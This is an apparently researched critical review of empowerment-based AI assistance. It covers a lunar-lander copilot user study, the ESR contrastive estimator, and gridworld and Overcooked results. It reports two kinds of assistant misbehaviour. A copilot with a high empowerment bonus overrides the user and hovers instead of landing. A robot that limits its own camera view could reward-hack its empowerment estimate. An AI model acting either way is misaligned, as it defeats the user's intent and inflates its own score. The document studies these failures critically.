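Reddy, Dragan and Levine used a different tolerance for each simulated pilot, ranging from 0.2 to 0.8, and a tolerance of 0.6 for human participants. Du and colleagues don't give the tolerance in their account of the lander experiments, although it directly affects how often a copilot overrides the pilot.

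### Simulated pilots

Du and colleagues began with simulated pilots based on the ones in the 2018 study. They trained a pilot that could see the flags, then made four impaired versions:

- The Noop pilot does nothing.
- The Laggy pilot repeats its last action with 85% probability at each step, so it holds an action for about seven steps on average.
- The Noisy pilot takes a wrong action 30% of the time.
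- The Sensor pilot fires the side thrusters to move towards the flags but never uses the main engine.

The researchers trained one ordinary copilot and one empowerment copilot with each impaired pilot, for 500 episodes each, and then tested every copilot with every pilot. The table gives each pilot's landing rate with its best copilot, over 100 episodes and 10 training seeds.

| Simulated pilot | Alone | With ordinary copilot | With empowerment copilot |
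|---|---|---|---|
| Unimpaired | 58.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Noop | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Laggy | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Noisy | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Sensor | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The Noisy pilot gained most from the bonus, but it did slightly worse with the ordinary copilot than alone. That is odd, because in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* a copilot without an empowerment bonus raised the Noisy pilot's landing rate from 15% to 24%. The two teams trained their pilots separately, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, Du and colleagues' ordinary copilot may have been a weak baseline for this pilot. If so, the 22-point gap overstates what the bonus contributes.

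The Laggy pilot got no measurable benefit from the bonus, as the difference of 1.1 points is well within sampling error. This is surprising because slow reactions are one reason people find the game hard, and a steadier craft should help a slow pilot more than most.

These are also best-case results, since Du and colleagues tried coefficients from 0.00001 to 10 and found that 0.001 worked best. Picking the best of several noisy results tends to exaggerate performance, and only the empowerment copilot had a coefficient to tune. This effect probably doesn't explain the whole gap for the Noisy pilot, but it could explain much of the 3.8-point gap for the Noop pilot. The user study is a better test in this respect because it used the coefficient already chosen in simulation.

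All the copilots had the same short training, and the comparison may depend on that. The landing reward comes only at the end of an episode, and an untrained copilot rarely earns it, while the empowerment bonus gives feedback at every step. Du and colleagues predicted that the bonus would produce a useful copilot faster. Their results fit this prediction, but they don't show whether a copilot without the bonus would catch up with more training.

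### Twenty human pilots

Du and colleagues recruited 20 people aged 21 to 49 (average age 25) for the user study. Each person practised for 25 episodes and then flew 50 with each copilot. The researchers didn't explain how the copilots differed, and they counterbalanced the order so that practice would not favour either one. Both copilots had already trained for 500 episodes with the Laggy pilot, and they continued training while the participants played.

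People landed successfully in 17% of episodes with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot, with standard deviations between participants of 9 and 7 percentage points. Out of 50 attempts, the average person made 16.5 landings with the empowerment copilot, eight more than with the ordinary one, but about two-thirds of attempts with the empowerment copilot still failed.

Du and colleagues report p < 0.0001 from a paired t-test, which compares each person's two results. The published averages are enough for a rough check. If the two conditions are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is

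√(9²/20 + 7²/20) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

The difference of 16 points is more than six times as large. A paired test also depends on how each person's two scores are related, which can't be worked out from the averages. In the worst case, where the people who did best with one copilot did worst with the other, the difference would still be about 4.5 standard errors. So luck is very unlikely to explain why these 20 people did better with the empowerment copilot.

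It is less certain that the training method caused the improvement. The paper doesn't report whether each participant's copilot was pretrained separately. If everyone started from the same two pretrained copilots, the test shows only that one was better than the other, because a lucky or unlucky training run would have affected all 20 people in the same way.

The study also had no condition in which people flew alone, so it can't show how much either copilot helped. Other studies of the game have included one. In *To the Noise and Back* (2023), 17 people flew with and without a copilot. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024), eight people flying alone landed at the goal 14% of the time. That version used joysticks and continuous thrust, so the comparison is loose, but it raises the possibility that Du and colleagues' ordinary copilot barely helped.

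If 20 people all had the same 33% chance of landing, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6.6 points between participants' landing rates over 50 attempts each. The observed standard deviation with the empowerment copilot was 7 points, so there is little sign that some participants were better than others. With the ordinary copilot, luck would produce about 5.3 points, but the observed figure was 9. The empowerment copilot may have made up for weak piloting, or it may have left people less room to affect the result. The best empowerment copilot landed only 9.7% of the time with the Noop pilot, which gives no input. That counts against the idea that the copilot was simply flying by itself, but Du and colleagues didn't run this test with the copilots from the user study.

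One reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper doubted that the copilots learned anything from the participants. The copilots had already flown 500 episodes with the Laggy pilot before flying 50 with people. The reviewer suggested comparing the pretrained copilots with those trained further with people, and later noted that the authors had not addressed the question. The final paper still claims that the empowerment copilot learned alongside each player in real time.

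If the reviewer is right, the difference in landing rates still holds, but one argument for the variance proxy is weaker. Du and colleagues chose a proxy that was fast to compute largely so that the copilot could train while someone was playing. If the training that mattered happened beforehand in simulation, they could have used a slower and more accurate estimate.

### What the participants reported

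Participants rated their agreement with seven statements about each copilot on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table, from Du and colleagues, gives the average ratings.

| Statement, in brief | Empowerment copilot | Ordinary copilot | p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I had enough control over the lander | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| The copilot often overrode useful controls | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.053 | 0.371 |
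| It gave too little assistance | 3 | 3.45 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| It gave too much assistance | 3.15 | 3.95 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| It improved over time | 6.25 | 5.75 | 0.096 | 0.672 |
| It made parts of the task easier | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| It increased my performance | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.032 | 0.21 |

The last column applies the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by seven, the number of questions. Without it, seven independent questions with no real differences would have about a 30% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. After the correction, only the statement that the copilot made parts of the task easier has a p-value below 0.05.

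The study was too small to show whether people felt a difference in control. They may have, since the correction is strict and all seven averages favour the empowerment copilot. But participants' ratings don't firmly support the claim that this kind of assistance preserves a person's autonomy. Participants leaned towards agreeing that even the empowerment copilot often overrode useful controls, with an average rating of 4.5, where 4 is neutral.

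Participants rated both copilots highly for improvement over time, but these ratings don't settle the reviewer's doubt about learning. The participants were also getting better at the game, and someone flying the lander can't easily tell whether the copilot has improved or their own flying has.

People also answered two questions comparing the copilots directly. The most common answer was 7, a strong preference for the empowerment copilot, but the average was only 4.9, with a standard deviation of 2. That average is about two standard errors above neutral, which is borderline evidence of an overall preference. People evidently disagreed about which copilot they preferred, even though they landed about twice as often with the empowerment copilot.

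### Steadier flight and weaker steering

Participants commented that the empowerment copilot slowed and steadied the lander but reduced their control over the left and right thrusters. Du and colleagues report that most users could work with this and used the extra stability to steer towards the flags. The ordinary copilot steadied the craft less consistently and sometimes took over completely. In one recorded flight, it swung the lander left while the user was trying to go right. In another, it failed to slow the craft, which came down too fast and crashed. On their project page, Du and colleagues caption one clip of it as overriding the human's actions "to crash".

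Those flights are selected examples. Du and colleagues didn't report how often each copilot replaced the user's input, even though the software makes that decision at every step and could easily record it. The only evidence that the empowerment copilot interfered less is therefore the survey, the comments and the clips.

The bonus leads to steadier flight because the copilot receives more of it over an episode by keeping the craft slow and upright. The bonus is higher when random inputs would scatter the craft across more positions. Speed alone doesn't reduce that scatter in open air, because it shifts all the resulting positions by the same amount. But a lander falling fast soon hits the ground, which ends the episode and any further bonus. A badly tilted lander is in similar danger, because its main engine no longer pushes straight up.

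This probably also explains the weaker steering. The side thrusters tilt the craft as well as moving it sideways, so a sideways command often makes it less stable. The bonus lowers the value of such commands, and the copilot rejects more of them.

If c is too high, the copilot overrides the pilot and hovers. Suppose, using made-up but plausible numbers, that a landing is worth 100 points, the copilot discounts future rewards by 1% per step, and a hovering lander has a variance score of 1. Hovering then earns c points per step, which adds up to about 100 × c after discounting. If c is 0.001, hovering is worth a tenth of a point, far less than landing, but if c is 10, it is worth 1,000 points, ten times as much as landing. The penalty for running out of time has almost no effect on the decision, because a 100-point penalty 900 steps away is worth about a hundredth of a point now.

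Under the control-sharing rule, that preference leads the copilot to override the user. A command to descend brings the craft closer to the end of the episode, so the command's value falls as c rises. Once that value drops below the cutoff, the copilot substitutes another action, such as firing the main engine, and keeps the craft in the air even if the user keeps trying to descend.

A literal reading of the published algorithm suggests that the software pools horizontal and vertical coordinates. If it does, the problem could be worse, because a craft directly above the origin would earn a larger bonus just for being higher.

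Stephen Zhao, in an online discussion of empowerment as a goal for AI systems, cites the hovering copilot as evidence that maximising human empowerment is not safe. He rejects the reply that the coefficient was set badly. He argues that people sometimes want to commit to a choice and accept having fewer options afterwards, and that an assistant that only maximises empowerment will resist this. The lander experiment supports his argument, because a small coefficient works when the landing reward outweighs the empowerment bonus, so the objective has to include the person's goal separately.

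A longer horizon would not solve the problem in this game, because the episode ends at touchdown and the assistant has nothing after a landing to count. In real life, an assistant that looked far enough ahead might favour landing, since a pilot who hovers until the fuel runs out will crash, whereas one who lands can get out and do other things.

A copilot can steady a craft too much even without an empowerment bonus. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine used a reward that included penalties for speed and tilt. Their 12 participants landed more often and crashed less often with help, but found the copilot too aggressive in stabilising the craft, which slowed the descent. Du and colleagues present stabilisation as a benefit that emerges from empowerment without hand-written rules, but they don't say whether their copilots kept Reddy, Dragan and Levine's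 penalties. A third copilot, trained with only the landing reward and a simple penalty for speed and tilt, would have shown whether the empowerment bonus does anything that the penalty can't.

### Was the copilot guessing the goal?

Du and colleagues describe the lander study as help with a goal-oriented task "without inference", but a reviewer of their paper questioned this. The copilot was rewarded for landing between the flags and had a record of the user's recent inputs. Because those inputs depend on where the flags are, the copilot could land successfully more often by inferring the user's destination from them. The reviewer thought this looked like a combination of goal-directed and goal-free help, which Du and colleagues had described as future work, and asked why the reward included landing at all if the method didn't need to know the goal.

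Du and colleagues agreed that the copilot would implicitly try to infer the landing site, but said it did so without an explicit list of candidate goals and might instead use whatever simpler internal summary improved its success. They also said the landing reward was necessary because a copilot that focused only on empowerment could prevent landings.

The answer describes the copilot fairly, but it means that the lander experiment does not test assistance without goals. Both copilots were trained on the user's task and could infer the destination from the inputs. They differed only in the empowerment bonus. The study therefore tests whether a small bonus improves a copilot that is already rewarded for helping the user land, and it apparently did for these 20 people.

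Results with the simulated pilots suggest that the copilots may have inferred little about the pilot's goal. The Sensor pilot always pushes towards the flags, so its inputs are almost a pure goal signal, while the Noop pilot gives no signal. A copilot that could use that signal should land much more often with the Sensor pilot. The best empowerment copilots landed 10.8% of the time with the Sensor pilot and 9.7% with the Noop pilot, a difference smaller than its standard error. The ordinary copilots did worse with the Sensor pilot than with the Noop pilot.

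A copilot can learn to read this signal. In one set of runs in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a copilot trained with the Sensor pilot landed 46% of the time with that pilot and 18% of the time with no input. Du and colleagues' copilots seem to have learned much less. With an empowerment copilot, the Noisy pilot landed far more often than the Noop pilot, but this doesn't require the copilot to infer anything, because the control-sharing rule passes acceptable commands straight to the craft. The empowerment copilot plausibly kept the lander stable while the pilot's own commands took it to the flags, which would fit what the participants described.

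The 2018 study also found that explicit Bayesian goal inference worked better for the Laggy pilot than giving the copilot raw inputs, when the copilot was given the possible landing sites and a roughly correct model of the pilot. Du and colleagues compared empowerment with explicit goal inference in the gridworld but not in the lander, so we can't tell from the user study which would have helped people more.

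### Later copilots for the same game

McMahan and colleagues argue that empowerment usually performs worse than goal inference because it does not directly help a person reach a goal. That criticism applies better to the gridworld assistant than to the lander copilot, which earned a reward for landing. They didn't test Du and colleagues' method, but they did test another solution to the problem of overriding. Their copilot replaces the pilot's action only if its own action has a higher expected reward for every possible landing site.

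The eight participants flew 90 episodes in each of three conditions, without knowing which condition they were in. They landed at the goal 14% of the time when flying alone, 68.2% with a copilot that was always active, and 91.7% with the selective rule. Although it had no empowerment bonus, the always-active copilot kept the craft in the air until time ran out in 13.8% of episodes, compared with 0.1% for the selective rule. Participants crashed more often with the selective rule than with the always-active copilot (8.2% against 3.6%), but they rated the selective rule higher for control and for how much their inputs mattered.

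These landing rates are much higher than the 33% in Du and colleagues' study, but the method needs far more knowledge of the task. McMahan and colleagues first trained an expert that could see the goal. They trained it for up to 3 million steps and used its values to judge every action. Du and colleagues' copilots had at most 500,000 steps of pretraining and never saw the flags. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* reports a 90% average success rate for human pilots, with a copilot that did not know whether the person was trying to land or to reach a point in the air. The versions of the game differ, so we can't use the percentages to rank the methods, but they make it hard to argue that 33% is close to the best a copilot can achieve without seeing the user's goal.

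These figures describe how well people fly with help. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) also measures how well simulated learners fly the lander once the copilot is removed. Learners trained with its method flew better unassisted than those who practised alone or with a copilot of the 2018 type. Du and colleagues didn't test their participants without a copilot afterwards, so it is unknown whether flying the steadier, assisted craft taught them to fly without help.

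## Estimating empowerment by contrastive learning

The variance proxy needs a simulator that can restart from any state, and it counts chance as control. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, by Myers, Ellis and colleagues, introduced ESR (Empowerment via Successor Representations), which needs no such simulator. ESR uses recordings of what the person did and which states followed to estimate effective empowerment, the information that the person's actual behaviour carries about later states.

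At each moment, the quantity to estimate is the average of

log [ P(future state | present state, person's action) ÷ P(future state | present state) ]

The future state lies a random number of steps ahead, averaging about ten when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and about a hundred when γ is 0.99. The log ratio is positive when knowing the person's action makes the state that followed look more likely.

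Both probabilities are hard to learn when a state is an image or the positions of many objects, because a program would have to assign probabilities to an enormous number of possible futures. Contrastive learning estimates their ratio without learning either probability.

### Matching situations with futures

Contrastive learning trains a program to tell pairs that belong together from pairs that don't. In the standard terms, summarized in *ViSA* (2026), each *anchor* has one *positive* example that goes with it and several *negative* examples from elsewhere. In ESR, the anchor is a state together with the actions taken there, the positive is a state from later in the same run, and the negatives are the later states paired with other anchors.

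Three neural networks turn these things into vectors, which are lists of numbers (normally 100 of them):

- φ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ) represents the present state, the assistant's action and the person's action.
- φ′(s, aᴿ) represents the present state and the assistant's action, without the person's action.
- ψ(s⁺) represents a future state.

To score how well a situation x fits a future y, the program takes the inner product x·y, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. For a batch of N true pairs, training maximises the sum over all pairs i of

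log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ) ] + log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(xⱼ·yᵢ) ]

The first fraction is the probability the program assigns to the right future for a given situation, out of the N futures in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the right situation for a given future. With four pairs and untrained networks, each fraction is about a quarter. Once the right pairing scores 3 and the wrong ones score 0, each fraction is about 0.87. ESR applies this loss twice, once to match φ with ψ and once to match φ′ with ψ.

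The best possible scores are log ratios. Suppose a future makes up 5% of all the futures in the data but follows one situation 90% of the time. It appears as that situation's true match 18 times as often as it would by chance, so the ideal score for the pair is the logarithm of 18, plus a constant.

### Subtracting one score from the other

After ideal training, and leaving the constants aside for a moment, the two scores are

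φ·ψ = log [ P(future | state, both actions) ÷ P(future) ]

φ′·ψ = log [ P(future | state, assistant's action) ÷ P(future) ]

Both scores contain P(future), the overall frequency of that future in the data. Subtracting the second score from the first cancels this term and leaves the log ratio of the future's probability with and without knowledge of the person's action.

Take a person with two equally likely actions, left and right, each of which reaches its own outcome 90% of the time. Suppose each outcome makes up 5% of all futures in the data. If the person goes left and the left outcome follows, the first score is log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.05) = 4.17 bits and the second is log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.05) = 3.32 bits. The difference is 0.848 bits. (The networks work in natural logarithms, where one bit is 0.693 units.) If the right outcome follows instead, the difference is log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5) = −2.32 bits. The average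 is

0.9 × 0.848 + 0.1 × (−2.32) = 0.531 bits

This matches the empowerment of the person in the slippery corridor described earlier. If a block makes both actions end in the same place, knowing the action doesn't help predict where the person ends up, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The icy patch, where the variance proxy failed, also scores 0, because the person's step doesn't affect where they slide.

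The second fraction in the loss matters because, with only the first, the program could add any number to all the scores of one situation without changing which future it picks. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the one-way loss leaves such an arbitrary factor, which can depend on the action, and *Arrive and Survive* (2026) warns that the scores therefore aren't directly comparable across actions. In ESR, this offset could make one of the assistant's moves look more empowering than another for no reason. The second fraction compares different situations for the same future, so the offsets can't vary independently. *Deep Clustering with a Constraint for Topological Invariance based on Symmetric InfoNCE* (2023) derives that the two-way loss leaves a single constant.

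Myers and colleagues say this constant doesn't change which assistant policy is best, which is true if every episode has the same length. They don't discuss episodes that end when the person reaches the goal. In those, a positive constant at every step would reward the assistant for delaying the person, and a negative one would reward it for finishing early.

### The reward and the training loop

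The assistant's reward at each step is

r = [ φ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ) − φ′(s, aᴿ) ] · ψ(g)

where g is a sampled future state. Each reward is therefore a noisy sample of the information. In the example above, it is 0.848 bits nine times in ten and −2.32 bits otherwise, so its standard deviation is 0.95 bits, nearly twice its average. Reinforcement learning can cope with this by averaging over many steps.

The training loop is short:

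1. Start with random networks and a random assistant.
2. Let the person and the assistant act together, and store what happens.
3. Update the three networks on stored runs with the matching loss.
4. Update the assistant by reinforcement learning, using the reward above.
5. Go back to step 2 until training settles.

The paper names soft actor-critic as its reinforcement-learning method in the main text but soft Q-learning in an appendix. Both methods add a bonus for randomness in the assistant's behaviour to the reward.

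The quantity the networks estimate keeps changing, because effective empowerment depends on what the assistant does, and the assistant changes after every update. Runs from early in training show what followed the person's actions when the assistant was still behaving at random, so an estimate that relies on them will be out of date.

### Predictable people score low

An action can't carry more information than there was uncertainty about which action the person would take. If a person has two possible actions and takes one of them 99% of the time, that uncertainty is 0.081 bits, which limits the person's effective empowerment at that step. With six possible actions, one still taken 99% of the time, the limit is at most 0.104 bits. These limits hold however many places the actions could lead to.

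Someone who walks straight to the kitchen every morning will therefore score close to zero, even if nothing stops them from going elsewhere. An assistant trained on this reward gains little by keeping that person's route clear and more by helping when their next move is hard to predict. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), a later paper on writing assistance, uses the same limit by having the assistant write text that anyone could have predicted, since writing it does little for the person's empowerment.

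*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* measures the information in a whole sequence of actions rather than in a single action. Ten choices between two actions with probabilities of 99% and 1% could together carry up to 0.81 bits, so scores from the two papers aren't on the same scale.

The geometric picture in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* hides this limit. It presents the person's mutual information as the size of the set of futures they can bring about, and equates it with the distance from the average future to the farthest one. The two are equal when the person chooses actions to maximise the information, but not when the person has two actions that lead to different places and takes one of them 99% of the time. The distance to the rare outcome is then log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, while the mutual information is still 0.081 bits.

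A person who always acts the same way for a given goal still scores above zero while the goal is hidden. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' version of the measure, which accounts for the whole history, such a person with four equally likely goals can generate at most 2 bits over an entire interaction. So although ESR never infers a goal, with this kind of user it rewards the assistant for making outcomes depend on the goal.

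That is still different from reaching the goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that swapping which goal leads to which outcome leaves the information unchanged. In their two-goal example, one interface delivers the intended outcome 90% of the time and the other never does, yet both score 0.9 bits. Likewise, if "left" and "right" each took the person the opposite way 90% of the time, the estimate in the earlier example would still be 0.531 bits. A real person would probably notice and swap their actions, but a simulated human with fixed behaviour would keep failing.

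### What the theorem guarantees

Myers and colleagues prove a result, Theorem 3.1, that links effective empowerment to how well the person does. It models the person as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected value). At β = 0 the person acts at random, and a large β means that they almost always take the best action. For γ close enough to 1, the theorem states

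√E ≤ (β ÷ e) × J

where E is effective empowerment, e is about 2.718, and J is the person's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Turned round, the average reward is at least (e ÷ β) × √E. If β is 10 and E is 0.25 in natural units, the person gets at least 0.14 on average. If β is 20, the same empowerment guarantees only 0.07, so the promise is weaker for people who choose more reliably.

The first assumption is that the person's possible reward functions are spread uniformly over states, so that no state matters more than another on average. This is a strange model of what people want. A 5-by-5 grid with one person and five identical blocks has about 1.06 million arrangements, and the assumption gives each one its own random value. But a person who only wants to reach a particular cell equally values all 42,504 arrangements that put them there, wherever the blocks are. Random draws would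 almost never produce that goal.

The second assumption is that every state is reachable with some probability. The proof relies on a stronger condition, that the distant future doesn't depend on where the person is now. That condition can fail even when every state is reachable from the start, for instance if the first step locks the person into one of two rooms.

J is an average over all the reward functions the person might have had, so even if both assumptions hold, an assistant can satisfy the bound while making one particular goal impossible. For example, the theorem does not guarantee that the assistant will clear the entrance to a narrow tunnel for someone who wants to reach its end.

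*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) also links information to reward. Three of its four authors worked on ESR, but this paper is about a single agent that chooses among its own learned skills. It proves that if rewards vary independently and evenly across states, the average reward from picking the best skill is at least about half the mutual information, in suitable units. The proof doesn't need a long horizon, but the result is only a lower bound, so a state with more empowerment can still be worse for the agent. In the paper's example, one starting point gives reliable access to two states and another gives less reliable access to three. The first has more empowerment but gives a lower average reward.

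Ji and colleagues also show that an uneven distribution of rewards can break the link altogether. A state can then have arbitrarily high empowerment while the choice of skill brings almost no benefit, because the agent isn't rewarded for the things it can control. In continuous worlds this can happen even with smooth rewards, since many skills may be easy to tell apart but end in nearly the same place.

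The strength of the bound also depends on the horizon. The theorem requires a "sufficiently large" γ without giving a threshold, but as γ approaches 1, the present action has less and less influence on the sampled future. Suppose a person presses one of two buttons at random at every step, and a lamp shows which button they pressed last. They have complete control over the lamp. With γ at 0.9, however, the sampled future is the next step only 10% of the time, and otherwise a later press has already replaced the present one. The present press therefore carries 0.0072 bits of information about the sampled future, and the discounted sum over the whole run is 0.072 bits. With γ at 0.99, these fall to 0.000072 and 0.0072 bits. Each time the horizon grows tenfold, effective empowerment falls about tenfold, and the reward that the theorem guarantees falls by a factor of about three.

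In worlds that forget the past, the bound guarantees almost nothing in the range where it applies, and a lasting hidden goal doesn't seem to change this. An action that reveals such a goal also reveals something about the distant future, but this information seems to fade too as the horizon grows. The theorem scales rewards so that their total stays between 0 and 1. Over a very long horizon, a single step barely changes that total, so a Boltzmann-rational person with a fixed β chooses almost at random. The case for ESR therefore has to rest mainly on the experiments, where the assistant's standard discount factor was 0.9.

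### What the ablations show

An ablation removes one part of a method to find out whether that part matters. Myers and colleagues ran theirs in the block world.

In one experiment, the researchers left the assistant's action out of the representations. The definition of effective empowerment doesn't require the action, but the assistant learned much better when it was included, especially with more blocks. The researchers suggest that including it makes the estimate less noisy and the true future easier to identify.

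Including the assistant's action also changes what the reward measures, which they don't discuss. Suppose the person and the assistant each have a switch that flips the same lamp, and both decide at random, at the same moment, whether to use it. The person's choice alone gives no information about whether the lamp will end up on, since the assistant's choice may undo it. Once the assistant's choice is also known, the person's choice gives 1 bit. The version of ESR that performs better would credit the person with that bit, although they can't control the lamp. In general, if the two choose independently in each state, adding the assistant's action never lowers the measured information. The reward may therefore credit an unpredictable assistant with giving the person control that they can't use.

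Another ablation tested a greedy assistant, which takes the action that looks most empowering at the current step and ignores later rewards. It did far worse than the standard assistant. This makes sense in a world of blocks, where the assistant may have to make a move that gains nothing before it can make one that frees the person.

Myers and colleagues also tried to remove the noise from the reward. If the vectors for future states are normally distributed, a formula gives the expected reward without sampling a future. This version worked less well, which they attributed to the extra structure the assumption requires in the representations.

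None of this tests whether the estimate is accurate. As evidence on whether the representations "effectively estimate empowerment", the paper reports the rewards that the simulated human earned in the block world. It also plots the estimated mutual information during training, which quickly becomes positive and stays positive. True mutual information is never negative, so this is only weak evidence of accuracy. A direct check was possible, because a 5-by-5 grid with two blocks has only 6,900 arrangements and a program could compute the exact value for each. Without that comparison, a good score shows that the assistant's reward trains a useful assistant, but not how closely that reward tracks effective empowerment.

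### What the method requires

ESR works only if the assistant can observe the person's actions, which in a game are button presses. In a real kitchen, software would first have to identify actions, such as reaching for a shelf, from video. Myers and colleagues leave that problem to future work. If the software mislabels actions at random, the empowerment estimate will be too low.

The method also assumes that the person and the assistant share one state space, so that both know the same things about the world. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant that can limit its own observations could engage in reward hacking, scoring well without doing its job. For example, a robot with a movable camera might raise its estimate by looking only at whatever the person is touching, without increasing the person's influence on the room.

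The assistant has to learn by trial and error alongside the person, which seems to be the hardest requirement to meet outside a simulation. It starts out behaving at random, and a training run in these experiments took roughly five to ten hours of computing. That is workable when a program stands in for the person, but few real people would tolerate a useless helper for that long. A real person would also change their behaviour during training, and every such change alters the quantity that the networks estimate.

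Learning from existing recordings would avoid some of this. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimates a single agent's own empowerment from stored data, and a bonus based on the estimate sped up later learning on several simulated tasks. The paper tested four other estimators on the same kind of data. One was at its maximum almost everywhere, and another was virtually unbounded. Recordings of a person working alone, or with a different helper, also don't show how a new assistant would change that person's influence.

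## Results in larger gridworlds and a cooking game

Myers and colleagues tested ESR on harder versions of the block world and in Overcooked, a cooking game for two players. A program took the user's role in both. The case for ESR rests mostly on these results, because its theorem guarantees so little.

### Adding more blocks

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* repeats the block task with two blocks and then with five, seven and ten. Ten blocks fill 40% of the 25-cell grid and allow about 49 million arrangements, compared with 6,900 for two. If the assistant can push each block in four directions, it has 8 possible moves with two blocks and 40 with ten.

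ESR had neither a simulator nor a model of the world. Apart from the random assistant, it had three main rivals:

- AvE had a simulator.
- Goal inference, in the version that Du and colleagues had used, had a model of the world and could work out the effect of a push before making it.
- Reward inference used inverse soft-Q learning, a 2021 method that learns from the user's behaviour how valuable each action seems to be. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the value of an action leaves the reward for that step, and the assistant then pursues that reward.

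With two blocks, ESR and AvE ended at about the same reward, but AvE got there faster, probably because a simulator can produce an estimate from the first step, whereas ESR's networks must learn theirs. With more blocks, ESR earned significantly more than AvE, which did worse than the random assistant. Goal inference and reward inference also failed on all but the easiest version. These results are averages over 20 training seeds, so a few bad runs probably don't explain them.

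The paper shows the gridworld results only as learning curves and doesn't define the reward scale, so readers can't convert them into success rates or compare them with the 100% that Du and colleagues reported. The vertical axes run to 30 with two blocks but only to 10 with ten, which suggests that even ESR's user earned much less in the crowded grid. ESR also needed far more training there, with curves that extend to about 250,000 steps for two blocks and 1.5 million for ten.

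Oddly, the trained assistant did worse than a random one. An inaccurate estimate would explain why AvE learned nothing useful, but an assistant that has learned nothing useful doesn't necessarily act at random. If a block can sit on the goal, as in Du and colleagues' version, ten stationary blocks will cover a randomly placed goal about 42% of the time, compared with 8% for two blocks. The random assistant picks any given block about once in ten steps, so a covered goal rarely stays covered for long. An assistant that keeps repeating the same moves, such as pushing one block back and forth, may never uncover it.

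ESR may have an advantage here that has little to do with contrastive learning. Suppose the user keeps walking into a block that covers the goal. AvE counts every free cell nearby towards the user's empowerment, including cells the user will never enter. But a user who keeps repeating a futile move has almost no effective empowerment, so ESR rewards the assistant for changing the situation. Myers and colleagues attribute AvE's failure to poor scaling and don't test this explanation. A good test would have been a version of AvE that simulated the user's real behaviour instead of random moves.

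The comparison with goal inference has the same weakness as in the two-block experiments. If the baseline still learns nothing while the user stands and waits, adding blocks gives it more chances to get stuck.

The curves include neither an unassisted user nor an oracle, so they show which assistant did best but not how close any came to solving the task. Myers and colleagues also say they study users who learn alongside the assistant, but report no separate results for these users.

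### The cooking game

In Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen on a grid and try to serve as many onion soups as they can before time runs out. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025), one of many studies that use the game, lists each player's six actions: moving in four directions, staying still, and interacting with whatever the player is facing. A pot needs three onions. According to the participant instructions in *CooT* (2025), the soup then cooks until a timer reaches 20, and a player has to fetch a dish, collect the soup and serve it. The two players can't occupy the same cell, so one can block the other's way.

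Myers and colleagues took their simulated human from earlier work by Laidlaw and Dragan. It was trained by behavioural cloning, which means it learned to predict what recorded players did in each situation. It is more realistic than a path planner because it reproduces some human habits and mistakes. But it only imitates moves, so it has no plan that a helper could support or frustrate, and it doesn't adapt to a partner's strange habits over several games.

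Cloning also creates a problem specific to ESR. A cloned player's behaviour varies partly because the recorded people differed and partly because the copy is imperfect, and effective empowerment counts all of this variation as choice. If the clone turns left by mistake, ESR is rewarded for making that turn affect what happens next, just as it would be if a person had chosen it.

The networks receive the kitchen as an image, and the paper presents this as a test of whether ESR scales to image-based tasks. The image is probably a stack of map-like layers showing where things are, because the software adds each player's action as another layer. This gives the networks much more information than a few coordinates would, but it is much easier to process than video from a kitchen camera. Both players can also see everything in the game, so ESR's assumption that they share one view of the world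 holds automatically.

The paper's text describes two kitchens, Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, and its results table adds a third, Asymmetric Advantages:

- **Cramped Room** has one pot. On the standard map, both players share six floor cells, in two rows of three.
- **Coordination Ring** has two pots and a path one cell wide around a central counter, so two players going opposite ways will collide.
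- **Asymmetric Advantages** puts the players in separate areas with two pots between them. Each area has its own onions, dishes and serving point.

### Scores in the three kitchens

The scores below are the team's average reward, with standard errors where Myers and colleagues report them. The last row is ESR's gain over the random assistant.

| Assistant | Cramped Room | Coordination Ring | Asymmetric Advantages |
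|---|---|---|---|
| ESR | 91.33 ± 4.08 | 8.40 ± 0.69 | 72.00 ± 5.37 |
| Reward inference | 39.24 ± 0.35 | 5.96 ± 0.20 | 60.33 ± 0.26 |
| AvE | 5.13 ± 1.31 | 5.69 ± 0.93 | 36.71 ± 1.71 |
| Random | 69.26 | 6.02 | 59.36 |
| ESR's gain over random | 32% | 40% | 21% |

ESR has the highest score in every kitchen. The evidence is strongest in Cramped Room, where the gap between ESR and the random assistant is 5.4 standard errors over 15 training seeds (treating the random score as exact, because the paper gives no error for it). In Coordination Ring, the gap is 3.4 standard errors, but from only five seeds. In Asymmetric Advantages, it is 2.4, and the paper doesn't give the number of seeds. If there were also five, the difference would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

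Results varied a good deal between training runs. A standard error of 4.08 over 15 seeds implies that individual ESR runs in Cramped Room typically differed from the average by about 16 points. If the runs follow a bell curve, someone who trained a single assistant would have about a one in twelve chance of getting one that does worse than the random assistant.

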